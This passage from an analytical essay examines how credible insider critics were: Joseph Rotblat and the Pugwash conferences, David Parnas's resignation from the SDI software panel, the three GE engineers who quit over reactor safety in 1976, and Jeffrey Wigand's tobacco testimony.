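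Historians have found the story more complicated. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed him out. French scientists working with the British wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a communist. This alarmed Groves and gave Chadwick a reason to remove the non-British members of his team. This included Rotblat, who had refused British citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland. Brown also notes that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Rotblat had warned readers in 1985 that he was leaving out personal matters, which were not necessarily unimportant.

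The dates help to distinguish between these explanations. Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark, so it can hardly have been decisive, and he told The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news about Germany. He remembered hearing it from Chadwick in October 1944, and the French dispute surfaced in December. If both dates are right, he had asked to leave before the dispute arose, although the dispute may have made Chadwick more willing to release him.

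But the October date depends on his memory 45 years later. Sherwin questioned it, because direct evidence about the German programme came only afterwards, from an Allied intelligence mission. Rotblat's account of the dinner also changed. In 1985 he recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to defeat the Soviets, but in 1989 he recalled Groves calling this only one purpose. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the 1985 version, "but no less noble". That seems fair. Rotblat had moral reasons for leaving, but he also had a missing wife, an awkward nationality and a home to return to, so his departure is weaker evidence of conviction than the obituary suggests.

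### How the Pugwash conferences worked

After the war Rotblat helped to found the Atomic Scientists' Association and organised the Atom Train, an exhibition that toured Britain to explain nuclear energy and its dangers. In 1948 he invited the prime minister, Clement Attlee, to visit it. Attlee declined on the advice of his foreign and defence ministers, according to History News Network's *The Political Rehabilitation of Joseph Rotblat*, a study based on formerly secret government files. Chadwick warned Rotblat that leaving academic nuclear physics for medicine would prevent his election to the Royal Society, but Rotblat left anyway and was not elected until he was 86.

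Rotblat became a public figure in 1954, when he explained the hydrogen bomb on BBC television after an American test had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. A few months later he met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust. Rotblat used the results to work out that the bomb was far more powerful than he had told viewers. Brown notes that he wrote this up despite official opposition and without using inside knowledge. The broadcast had impressed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who recruited him to sign the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned that nuclear war could destroy civilisation.

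The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in July 1957 at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Rotblat did most of the organising. Few people outside his circle knew why he had resigned from Los Alamos, so his resignation can't have led many of them to trust him. A former editor of *Nuclear Times*, a leading antinuclear magazine, recalls in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* that he had never heard of Rotblat before the 1985 article. The kind of conversion message that the experiments tested therefore contributed little to Pugwash.

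Its meetings were private, and everyone attended as an individual. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *British Pugwash Group* says these rules made discussions candid and flexible in a way that official East–West talks seldom were. A Soviet physicist could suggest an idea without committing Moscow to it, an American could criticise it without rejecting a Soviet offer, and either could then describe the conversation to officials at home. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes that August's conference in Cambridge as small, informal and devoted to one subject, like the earlier ones.

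Some participants needed access to governments for this to matter. John Cockcroft, a member of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, consulted the Foreign Office before joining the advisory body of the British Pugwash committee. Such connections made both sides suspicious of the conferences. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, American critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

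### From suspicion to official blessing

British officials shared the American suspicion at first. In 1958 the Foreign Office thought that communists would use the next conference to win support for a ban on nuclear weapons. When Rotblat asked Cockcroft whom to invite, Cockcroft and the Foreign Office arranged for a firm supporter of government policy to go. Officials still regarded the meetings as little better than "Communist front gatherings".

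By the summer of 1960 the government had grown more interested in arms control, and the Foreign Office was urging Cockcroft to recruit more politically reliable scientists. One official hoped the Royal Society would sponsor the British participants and that Rotblat's committee would then close down. Rotblat resisted the government's suggestions about topics and guests. In October 1963 an official was still complaining that Rotblat ignored the Foreign Office's views.

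Nevertheless, a defence ministry official described Pugwash in January 1962 as "now a very respectable organization", and the Foreign Office told a sceptical Home Office that it had "official blessing". The Foreign Office also gave Pugwash two sums of £500 that year, through Cockcroft, according to a note in the Zuckerman Archive, *Pugwash, 5/3/68* (1968). One official explained the change of attitude by saying that the meetings would educate Soviet experts, that British scientists might pick up useful ideas and were unlikely to embarrass the government, and that a conference might conceivably prepare the way for a breakthrough. Officials accepted Pugwash partly because they saw little risk in it, so their support doesn't show that it had persuaded them.

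### Did Pugwash help to produce the test ban?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. History News Network says Pugwash played a key part in bringing it about, and treats the honour Britain awarded Rotblat in 1964 for organising the conferences as a sign that the government agreed. But a government may honour someone for running a useful forum even if the forum did not lead to a treaty. Rethinking Security (2025) reports that people widely credit Pugwash with laying the foundations for this treaty and several later ones. Physics World's *A remarkable legacy* (2008) makes the milder claim that its discussions contributed.

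None of these accounts traces a particular Pugwash proposal to a government's negotiating position, which would be much stronger evidence. The timing is suggestive, since Pugwash held two conferences in England in August and September 1962, less than a year before the treaty. But public alarm about radioactive fallout was also pushing governments towards a treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis that October had frightened both sides. The historians Kraft and Sachse, who edited *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a book about the early conferences, conclude more cautiously that Pugwash enjoyed "a degree of success" in its first decade. Pugwash probably made agreement easier by letting scientists on each side learn what the other might accept, but it is unknown whether the treaty would have failed without it.

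### Parnas and the missile-defence panel

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". Its planners imagined sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

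In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI asked Parnas to join a panel on the computing problems, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June with 17 pages of memoranda, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that he was the first scientist hired by the office known to have quit.

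Parnas had advised the US Navy since the early 1970s and had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He wrote that his conclusions were not political and that he had not objected to defence work in the past. In the experiments described earlier, speakers who went against their own background tended to persuade more people, so this history probably made his opposition more persuasive, although nobody measured its effect.

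### Why the software could not be trusted

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with a difference between software and most other engineering. Engineers can describe many physical systems with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If they test such a system at several points in its normal range, they can be fairly sure how it behaves in between. Software lacks this property because one changed condition can send a program down a completely different path.

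Testing every path is impossible for all but tiny programs. Suppose a program's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions. These have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and testing a thousand every second would take about 35 years. Computer hardware also has an enormous number of states, but engineers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test thoroughly. Software rarely has this repeated structure.

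Parnas explained how programmers nevertheless produce usable software. They do not expect to get it right the first time. They test the program, release it when they are finding new errors slowly enough, and keep fixing it while it is in use. He described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam with debugging notes on their walls. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive tests on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to combat, and errors still turned up in battle.

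SDI's programmers could not work like this. A realistic test would need a mass attack by an enemy using its real decoys and tactics, which would happen only in an actual war. The programmers would have to guess how the enemy's missiles behaved, and the enemy could change that behaviour on the day. Nobody could predict which satellites and communication links would survive the opening minutes. The calculations would have strict deadlines, but no one could know in advance how many targets the computers would have to handle. The battle would be over too quickly for anyone to find and fix a mistake.

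Engineers build systems that keep working when parts of them break, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought the battle software met none of these conditions.

Most of the other essays consider methods that might make SDI's software reliable. Parnas had led a Navy project since 1977 to show that better methods could work on real military software. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still running in 1985. It had convinced him that the methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they depend on experience of building similar systems, which nobody had for SDI. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program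 matches its specification, and SDI's designers did not know enough to write a specification they could trust. He expected no help from the artificial intelligence of the time, much of which consisted of rules of thumb that programmers added one at a time until nobody understood the whole program. He concluded that even if SDI's builders produced a working system, they would "never be able to believe, with any confidence," that they had succeeded.

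### The reply from the panel

The remaining members published their answer in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. They concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that could be developed in the next several years. But they accepted much of what Parnas had written, including that software of this size would contain errors, that no single technique would solve the problem, and that nobody could test the full system short of a war. They even judged the designs they had seen from SDI's contractors infeasible, because the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and assumed they could add the software cheaply later.

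They proposed a design that placed fewer demands on its software. The contractors had assumed tight coordination, with every part of the system sharing information about every target. The panel calculated that in some cases this improved performance by only about 20 per cent, while making the system much harder to test. It preferred loosely connected groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own. Engineers could then test one group and infer how the whole system would perform, run the real software against simulated attacks, and keep testing it with simulated data after deployment.

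The panel compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested all at once either. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 80 hits from 100 launches, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The comparison holds only if the satellite groups also fail independently. If each of ten groups has an 80 per cent chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all run the same program and one hidden flaw would disable them all, the chance is one in five. Testing one group thoroughly would make such a flaw less likely, but only if the simulated attack resembled the real one.

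The two sides argued before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 December. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985), a New York Times report, describes Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointing to the US telephone network, which was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas replied that people used the telephone network constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. He also told the senators that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs. Danny Cohen, who had chaired the Eastport panel, expected no breakthrough in software but thought that programmers could do the job. He suggested that critics had turned to software because progress on sensors and other technology had undercut their earlier objections.

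Parnas had the stronger argument about Reagan's stated goal of making missiles obsolete. To achieve that, a country must trust its shield enough to rely on it, and the panel offered no way to gain that much trust. But the panel was defending a more modest system, and did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It thought they would be worth having if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, which software with unknown flaws might still do.

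### What the resignation changed

Less than six months after he resigned, Parnas obtained a hearing in Congress at which senators could compare both cases. Gordon reports a debate but no decision, and there is no good evidence that it altered SDI's funding. Parnas's papers also reached the White House. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985), an index to the files of the National Security Council official Jack Matlock, lists his letter and essays but does not show whether anyone acted on them.

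The SDI office endorsed the panel's finding that battle management was the "paramount strategic defense problem" and that engineers had to design the software and the rest of the system together. Parnas may have contributed to the finding, since the panel thanked him in its report. But he cannot take much of the credit, because before he joined, an official study had already warned against leaving the software until last. The United States never built the system, but this does not show that he was right, because the programme also faced objections about cost, other technology and the arms race, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

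The effect on computer scientists is easier to see. Two journals, *American Scientist* and *Communications of the ACM*, printed the essays in full. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky describes attending a nationally reported debate at MIT that autumn, where four prominent computer scientists argued about SDI's computing. Programmers kept reading the essays for their lessons about large projects in general. More than twenty years later, Wordyard (2007) called them "a landmark of the literature".

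Parnas became more political. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), an interview with Peace Magazine, he urged people to vote on the arms race alone and advised Canada to rely less on the United States. Readers who first encountered him there could reasonably have suspected him of slanting the facts, but his essays were already in print, and readers could check their reasoning without trusting him. He had expected to lose his military contracts at once and was surprised that he did not. He also said that scientists had privately admitted to him that Reagan's version of SDI was not real, but supported it because it brought money to their laboratories. If he was right, the public debate understated the doubts of the people who knew most about SDI.

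### A private channel and a public argument

Rotblat gave people outside the project nothing they could use when he left, and twelve years passed before the first Pugwash conference. The conferences were valuable because hostile governments let their scientists attend, which kept people from both blocs talking and made the division between them a little less severe. But the conferences therefore depended on official tolerance, and Rotblat might easily have lost control of them when the British government tried to choose the guests and replace the organiser. His influence is also hard to judge because the conversations were private, and the most important ones left the least public evidence.

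Parnas gave overseers arguments they could use immediately. His opponents had to answer him point by point, and they conceded several of his premises in an official report, which is more than most departing insiders get. The dispute stayed technical enough for people who disagreed about SDI to learn from each other. But he had no role in the programme after the argument ended, and its officials were free to accept only the parts of his case that suited them.

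Parnas could publish his whole case because the panel's discussions were unclassified and his argument rested on general facts about software. Rotblat could not have explained himself in 1944 without exposing a secret wartime weapons programme. A worried employee whose evidence is confidential test results is closer to Rotblat's position. That employee needs either an overseer who is entitled to see the results or a way to make the same argument from public facts.

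## The three General Electric engineers who turned against nuclear power in 1976

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed US nuclear reactors, had a right to see the industry's confidential test results, and could order owners to change their reactors. In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric (GE), which designed many of those reactors, and took detailed safety concerns to Congress. They also joined a campaign to restrict nuclear power in California, and critics soon asked whether politics explained their resignations.

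### Three managers and a fire

Gregory Minor and Richard Hubbard were both 38, and Dale Bridenbaugh was 44. Time described them as middle managers at GE's nuclear division in San Jose. Hubbard had designed control rooms and worked with government regulators. Minor was responsible for many safety and control systems. Castleman (1976) reported in *Proposition 15*, an article for the Ann Arbor Sun, that Minor had been at GE for sixteen years and earned $30,000 a year. Bridenbaugh had helped build, start up and repair the first large commercial nuclear plant. He had also led an industry group that reviewed containment, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. In his last job at GE, he tracked how the company's reactors performed and coordinated repairs.

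In March 1975 a fire broke out at Alabama's Browns Ferry nuclear plant, whose control room Minor had worked on. His son later told Guernica that a worker checking for leaks with a candle had set fire to the electrical system. The essential systems had backups, but the builders had run all the cables through one tunnel, so a single fire could disable both the systems and their backups. The plant shut down without a disaster. Minor said the fire had shaken him, because he had thought GE had "built in overkill". All three men also disliked US plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and were alarmed that India had exploded an atomic bomb.

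The three engineers resigned together on 2 February 1976 and called in the press to announce that they would work full time for a measure on California's June ballot. Minor's resignation letter called nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". Castleman's version of the letter left out the weapons, which made the warning about reactors alone.

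On 18 February the three testified before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They said that the Browns Ferry fire had nearly caused a meltdown, and that human error had seriously endangered plants many times even though designers tried to allow for it. The committee's record of the hearings, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to 1,797 pages.

### How GE and the regulators answered

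The day before the engineers testified, the NRC's chairman asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of specialists, to examine their statements and those of an NRC employee who had also resigned. He wanted to know whether they had raised anything new and whether the NRC needed to act. The committee divided the claims among five working groups. GE's engineers answered many of the claims at a public meeting on 25 March, and the transcript of that meeting is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Working Group No. 4* (1976).

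| Subject | The three engineers' concern | GE's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes that spread returning water inside the reactor | Operators cannot detect a crack while the plant is running | True, but a large break would make the reactor's power visibly uneven. Six of 20 inspected plants had cracks, and none of the pipes had come apart |
| Vibration in the core | One repair involves drilling used fuel, which is nearly impossible without high risk to the public | GE had drilled such fuel safely, and owners could install new, pre-drilled fuel instead |
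| Control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction | The rods may lose the boron that makes them work | Only special test rods had failed, and many rods would have to fail together to matter |
| Emergency sprays that cool the core | GE tested the spray pattern in cold air, but in an accident the core would be full of steam | Steam narrows the spray from some nozzles, but the sprays overlap, and in all but the oldest plants rising water would also cool the core |
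| Containment | The designers did not allow for the sudden forces that a major loss of cooling water could cause | GE and the plants' owners were re-examining the design and had already made some changes |

GE's licensing manager told the meeting that the critics had not raised "a single new issue". Less than three weeks later, the advisory committee's chairman gave Congress a list of six that had been new to the committee. *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* (Moeller, 1976) reports that the NRC's staff had already dismissed four of them without telling the committee. These four included outdated training simulators and the possibility that water from fire hoses could start a nuclear reaction in stored fuel. The fifth issue was whether all control rooms should follow one standard design to reduce human error.

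The sixth was the emergency spray. In 1974 a Swedish reactor manufacturer had found that steam could narrow the spray from its nozzles. GE repeated the tests with its own nozzles, found the same effect in some of them and told the NRC's staff. But the advisory committee never received the minutes of the September 1974 meeting at which the staff and GE discussed the effect. The staff still thought it did not matter much, although GE was still studying its oldest reactors. So the engineers had brought a real test result to specialists who should have heard of it earlier, even if the problem turned out to be minor.

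Containment was a more serious problem. In the Mark I, GE's early containment design, a steel vessel around the reactor connects to a ring-shaped pool of water. If a large pipe breaks, steam rushes into the pool and condenses, which limits the pressure. Tests for a later design showed that the rushing steam could put forces on the structure that the Mark I's designers had not calculated. Bridenbaugh told ABC News, in *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011), that these forces could "tear the containment apart".

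GE did not deny the problem. GE and the plants' owners were running small-scale tests, and operators had adjusted the air pressure inside Mark I containments to gain some margin. GE argued that plants could keep running in the meantime because their design was stronger than necessary. Bridenbaugh told Today in 2011 that he had wanted some plants to shut down until the analysis was complete, and that he left because GE and the utilities refused.

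"No new issue" was a good answer to the charge that GE had hidden something, but it did not show whether the plants should keep running. Moeller told Congress that regulators could accept only a few unresolved problems that might cause an unlikely but serious accident, because the risks add up. He said the limit was difficult to calculate, so the committee relied largely on engineering judgement. An experienced engineer could therefore know the same facts as the NRC and reasonably reach a different conclusion.

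The general claim about all life on the planet had much less support. The advisory committee thought designers had protected the public well by building in several layers of safety. For new reactors, it proposed a target of less than one serious accident per reactor in a million years of operation. According to Castleman, the United States had more than 50 nuclear plants and planned 200 more by 2000. If 250 reactors just met the target, the chance of a serious accident at one of them would be one in 4,000 each year. Real reactors might have been much more dangerous than the target, but even a terrible accident at one plant would not threaten all life. The engineers' jobs had also given them no special knowledge of how nuclear weapons spread.

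### The Reed Report

In their testimony the engineers also pointed to the Reed Report, an internal study GE completed in 1975, and implied that it described safety problems the company had not disclosed. General Electric (1978) gave its side in a legal filing that quotes the congressional hearings. NRC staff visited GE's Washington office on 22–24 February, within a week of the testimony, and two senior specialists read the whole report. They found no new safety concerns and concluded that the study was mainly about marketing. They also noted that the report mentioned problems with safety implications but did not analyse how dangerous those problems were.

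GE had listed 27 issues in the report that it might have had to disclose, and concluded that the NRC already knew about every one that mattered for safety. It gave the NRC this list in March 1978, after a congressman had asked for one. The NRC had not kept a copy of the report, and that October GE was fighting a subpoena for it in an Oklahoma licensing case. The available evidence suggests that the engineers were wrong about hidden dangers. But because they had named a document, regulators could check the accusation in days, while the public had to trust either GE or the regulators.

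### Did coordination make them less credible?

Time quoted a GE spokesman who denied that the three had ever raised "any broad concern" with their managers. The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. Both could be true, because the spokesman denied only broad concerns, and wanting to shut particular plants is a specific one. Memos from 1975 would be better evidence than either side's account.

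Reporters also found that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that tried to strengthen human relationships and teach reverence for life. A former member said people there had "a fervor about changing the world for the better". Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" the three to nuclear hazards. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that they had decided in December to resign and had planned the announcement with another member, James Burch. Burch was president of Project Survival, a group campaigning for the June ballot measure, and he helped them get as much attention as possible.

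The resignations of three friends who reached their decision in the same discussion group may provide little more evidence than one resignation would. The same applies to colleagues who follow an admired researcher out of a lab. The engineers' resignations would be even weaker evidence if the foundation's members would have turned against nuclear power whatever they had seen at work.

The planned timing is much less informative, because the engineers would have wanted voters to hear them before the election whether they honestly feared an accident or only wanted a political victory. Time reported that nobody doubted the men's sincerity, and they had given up well-paid jobs. Minor had three children and was prepared to become an electrician, his son recalled. The experiments on motives suggest that suspicion can still damage a critic's reputation, but it has no bearing on a physical claim,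 such as the finding in GE's own tests that steam narrowed some of the sprays.

### The vote on Proposition 15

The ballot measure, Proposition 15, gave the industry two deadlines, according to its official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*. After one year, nobody could build a new nuclear plant or run an existing one above 60 per cent of its licensed power unless operators guaranteed full compensation for accidents. After five years, existing plants would have to cut their power by a further 10 per cent each year unless two-thirds of the state legislature agreed that their safety and waste systems worked.

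Opponents of the measure organised too. On 29 April five Stanford professors, including the physicists Felix Bloch and Robert Hofstadter and the computer scientist John McCarthy, asked colleagues to sign a scientists' and engineers' statement against it. They wanted signatures by 10 May so that they could place an advertisement "aimed at influencing the election", and they argued that the measure would stop all investment in new nuclear projects for years while lawsuits went to the Supreme Court (Ashley, Bloch and colleagues, 1976). Like the engineers, the professors coordinated and timed their statement, and none of the five listed a post in nuclear engineering. GE, which also had a stake in the result, had given $20,000 to the campaign against the measure by January, according to *Nuclear Power*, a pamphlet that supported Proposition 15 (Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues, 1976).

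On 8 June, voters rejected the measure by 67.49 per cent to 32.51 per cent (4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430), according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. The electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found the measure too drastic. The company had campaigned against it, but its explanation is plausible because opponents had stressed higher bills and lost jobs. A voter could also have believed everything Bridenbaugh said about containment and still not wanted to close every plant in the state. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the public believed the engineers.

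California's legislature passed its own nuclear laws around the time of the vote. The three engineers had testified to one of its committees in March, but the ballot campaign was also pressuring legislators, so it is unclear how much the testimony contributed. The campaign also spread beyond California. *Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, counted similar measures on the November ballot in Oregon and Colorado and efforts in about 20 other states. Bridenbaugh volunteered in Oregon, Colorado, Washington and Arizona as well as California.

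### From campaigners to expert witnesses

Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh then formed MHB Technical Associates, a consulting firm in San Jose. By 1981 its clients included state agencies in California, New York, Illinois, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma and Minnesota, and official bodies in Norway and Sweden. Bridenbaugh had also advised the NRC on making reactors safer. These details come from his CV, which is attached to the *Affidavit of Dale G. Bridenbaugh and Richard B. Hubbard* (1981). The CV cannot show how much clients valued the work, but the client list is strong evidence that the engineers could still find work as experts after the campaign.

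Some of their technical work held up well. In 1977 they helped the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, critique the government's main study of reactor accidents. In January 1979, after an expert review, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. MHB also assessed the risks of Sweden's Barsebäck plant, and Swedish regulators thought the assessment's methods and results would be useful in their own work.

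Minor reached a much larger audience as a technical adviser on *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film in which an operator misreads the level of cooling water and nearly causes a meltdown. Twelve days after its release, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake during a real accident. The advisory committee's 1976 list had included training simulators and control-room design, which both affect how well operators understand what a reactor is doing.

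The 1981 affidavit is a good example of MHB's later style. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted permission to load fuel into its new Diablo Canyon reactor and test it at up to 5 per cent of full power. California's governor, Jerry Brown, opposed this, and Hubbard was advising his lawyers. Bridenbaugh and Hubbard estimated that fuel loading and testing would take about 60 days, or 90 at most. They compared the start-up dates of three similar reactors and cited the plant manager's forecast of 58 days. They argued that regulators should finish their safety reviews first, because even a short test would make parts of the plant radioactive, so any later repairs would take longer and cost more.

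Bridenbaugh and Hubbard said they were not estimating the probability of an accident. The NRC could check almost every step of their argument, and most of it would hold even if the reactor was quite safe. Minor's warning about all life on the planet had given regulators nothing comparable to check. MHB had a motive to find faults, since many of its clients opposed or questioned particular plants. But the affidavit relied heavily on the electricity company's own documents, so the company could easily have exposed a mistake.

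Publicity from the resignations probably helped MHB find its first clients, and the engineers' years at GE gave those clients a reason to hire them. States and regulators could still use the engineers' knowledge long after Californians had rejected the measure the three resigned to support. The resignations' effect inside GE is harder to identify. The company had begun re-examining the Mark I before the three left, and their departure removed a manager who had wanted the review to go further.

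### What Fukushima did and did not prove

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 15 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its emergency cooling (Salehi, 2018, *Mitigating Consequences of Flooding in a Typical Boiling Water Reactor*). Five of the plant's six reactors had Mark I containments. Journalists rediscovered the GE engineers within days, and Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* presented the accident as the one the engineers had foreseen. NBC Bay Area reported that the engineers had quit because the reactor might be unstable in an earthquake.

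Bridenbaugh was more careful, saying that as far as he knew, the owners had fixed the flaws he identified. His 1975 objection concerned the sudden forces after a loss of cooling water, whereas *Disaster by Design*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes the meltdown in Fukushima's first reactor to a station blackout, in which a plant loses both outside electricity and its backup supply. GE told ABC News that it had strengthened the steel structures and added devices to spread the steam in US plants, and had shared its responses to NRC orders with the Japanese industry. If Fukushima had the same fixes, the accident did not test his original claim, because the part he had worried about had changed.

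He did think that the Mark I was "less forgiving" than some other designs. Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, had also told an industry conference in 1986 that he had less confidence in GE's containments than in larger ones. GE replied in *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011) that the hydrogen explosion at Fukushima happened in the outer building, not in the main containment. But the hydrogen came from overheated fuel, so it must first have leaked or been released from the main containment. Fukushima therefore supports the view that the Mark I performs poorly in accidents beyond what its designers planned for.

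The Fukushima accident had more in common with Minor's reason for leaving than with Bridenbaugh's. The Browns Ferry fire had disabled several safety systems because their cables ran through the same tunnel, and at Fukushima one natural disaster disabled both the normal power supply and the backups. Minor had recognised that adding backups does little good if the same event can destroy them all, though he had not predicted a tsunami.

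## Testimony backed by company documents: Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen

Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen both accused large companies of hiding what they knew about their products. Wigand relied mainly on his memory of what people had told him at a tobacco company, but others could compare his story with thousands of pages that a stranger had leaked separately. Haugen copied Facebook's records herself before she left.

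### Wigand's contract and the delayed interview

In 1989 Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest US tobacco company. He earned about $300,000 a year and hoped to develop a less harmful cigarette. The company dismissed him in March 1993, whereas most of the other people in these cases chose to leave.

A few months later Brown & Williamson sued him for discussing his severance package, and stopped his severance pay and his family's health insurance. One of his daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care. To get the insurance back, he signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, a Vanity Fair article (Brenner, 1996), describes the agreement as so strict that saying anything about the company might breach it. OpenAI's exit contracts later gave departing employees a similar choice between money and speaking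 freely.

In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. On 12 September the network's chief lawyer, Ellen Kaden, warned its journalists about "tortious interference", which means persuading someone to break a contract with somebody else. Proving that Wigand was right could have protected CBS from a libel claim but not from a claim of tortious interference, because he would have broken his contract even if everything he said was true.

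Nobody had yet threatened to sue CBS over the interview. But ABC had just settled a $10 billion libel suit from another tobacco company, Philip Morris, and CBS was negotiating a merger. The CBS chairman, Laurence Tisch, also controlled the company that owned Lorillard, a cigarette maker run by his son. In November CBS broadcast a version of the story without the interview. Tisch denied any part in the decision to leave it out.

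### The deposition and the dossier

Wigand testified under oath before CBS broadcast its interview with him. Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and Cornwell's *Whistleblower set to put a match to tobacco barons* describes how Wigand answered a subpoena in that case after a legal fight. His lawyer warned him that he might go to jail when he returned to Kentucky, where Brown & Williamson was trying to silence him through the courts. He testified anyway, on 29 November in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The Wall Street Journal published extracts from the deposition on 26 January 1996, and CBS finally broadcast the interview on 4 February.

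Brown & Williamson had meanwhile hired investigators to search Wigand's past and a public relations consultant, John Scanlon, to pass their findings to journalists. The resulting 500-page dossier accused Wigand of shoplifting, beating his wife, lying about his career and making false insurance claims. It included matters as small as a disputed $95.20 claim for dry cleaning. The company gave the dossier to the Wall Street Journal, apparently without checking the accusations.

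The Journal checked the main accusations and found that many of the serious ones rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence" and that some were false, including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. These findings appear in a transcript of the broadcast, which Lautenberg entered in the Congressional Record as part of *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (1996). The company's lawyer told CBS that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

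Some of it was true. In Time's *Jeffrey Wigand Doesn't Live Here Anymore*, Wigand admitted that he had had a serious fight with his wife and then attended anger-control classes. He had also testified earlier that a safe cigarette was impossible and that, as far as he knew, the company had never committed fraud. He said he had been following its legal department's advice. The contradiction with his later account was a fair reason to doubt his word, unlike the dry cleaning, which had nothing to do with cigarettes.

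The attack was an example of what Martin and Rifkin call organizational jiu-jitsu. Don Hewitt, who ran *60 Minutes*, at first repeated Scanlon's accusations to colleagues but later decided that the campaign against Wigand had to be part of the story.

### What the leaked papers confirmed

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied the company's confidential files. According to PBS, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of 4,000 pages in May 1994 with the return address "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who promotes smoking. Glantz and his colleagues analysed the papers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. One of their articles, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), also lists documents obtained from Congress and from a former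 officer of the parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), among its sources, so the case against Brown & Williamson did not depend on a single leak.

| Wigand's claim | What supported or contradicted it |
|---|---|
| The company knew that nicotine was addictive | Strong support. Glantz said the papers showed that Brown & Williamson and BAT had known this 30 years earlier |
| It used ammonia to make nicotine act faster | The company's own manual for tobacco blenders described the process |
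| It had done biological research that colleagues told him did not exist | The leaked files contained such studies |
| It kept coumarin, a flavouring that causes tumours in mice, in pipe tobacco | Documents showed its use until at least 1992. The company said it had since removed it and that smokers had never been at risk |
| A company lawyer removed talk of safer cigarettes from the minutes of a scientific meeting | Disputed. The papers showed lawyers controlling other research, but this lawyer denied the charge under oath |
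| Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, told him to stop discussing a safer cigarette | Wigand's word and his diary. The company denied it |

The testimony had the most support on what the company knew and the least on what people said to each other in private. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that Wigand said he wrote his diary entries within weeks of the conversations. That makes them better evidence than a memory several years old, but they are still his own account. Sandefur died the day before Wigand began another round of testimony in July 1996, so no jury could hear both men.

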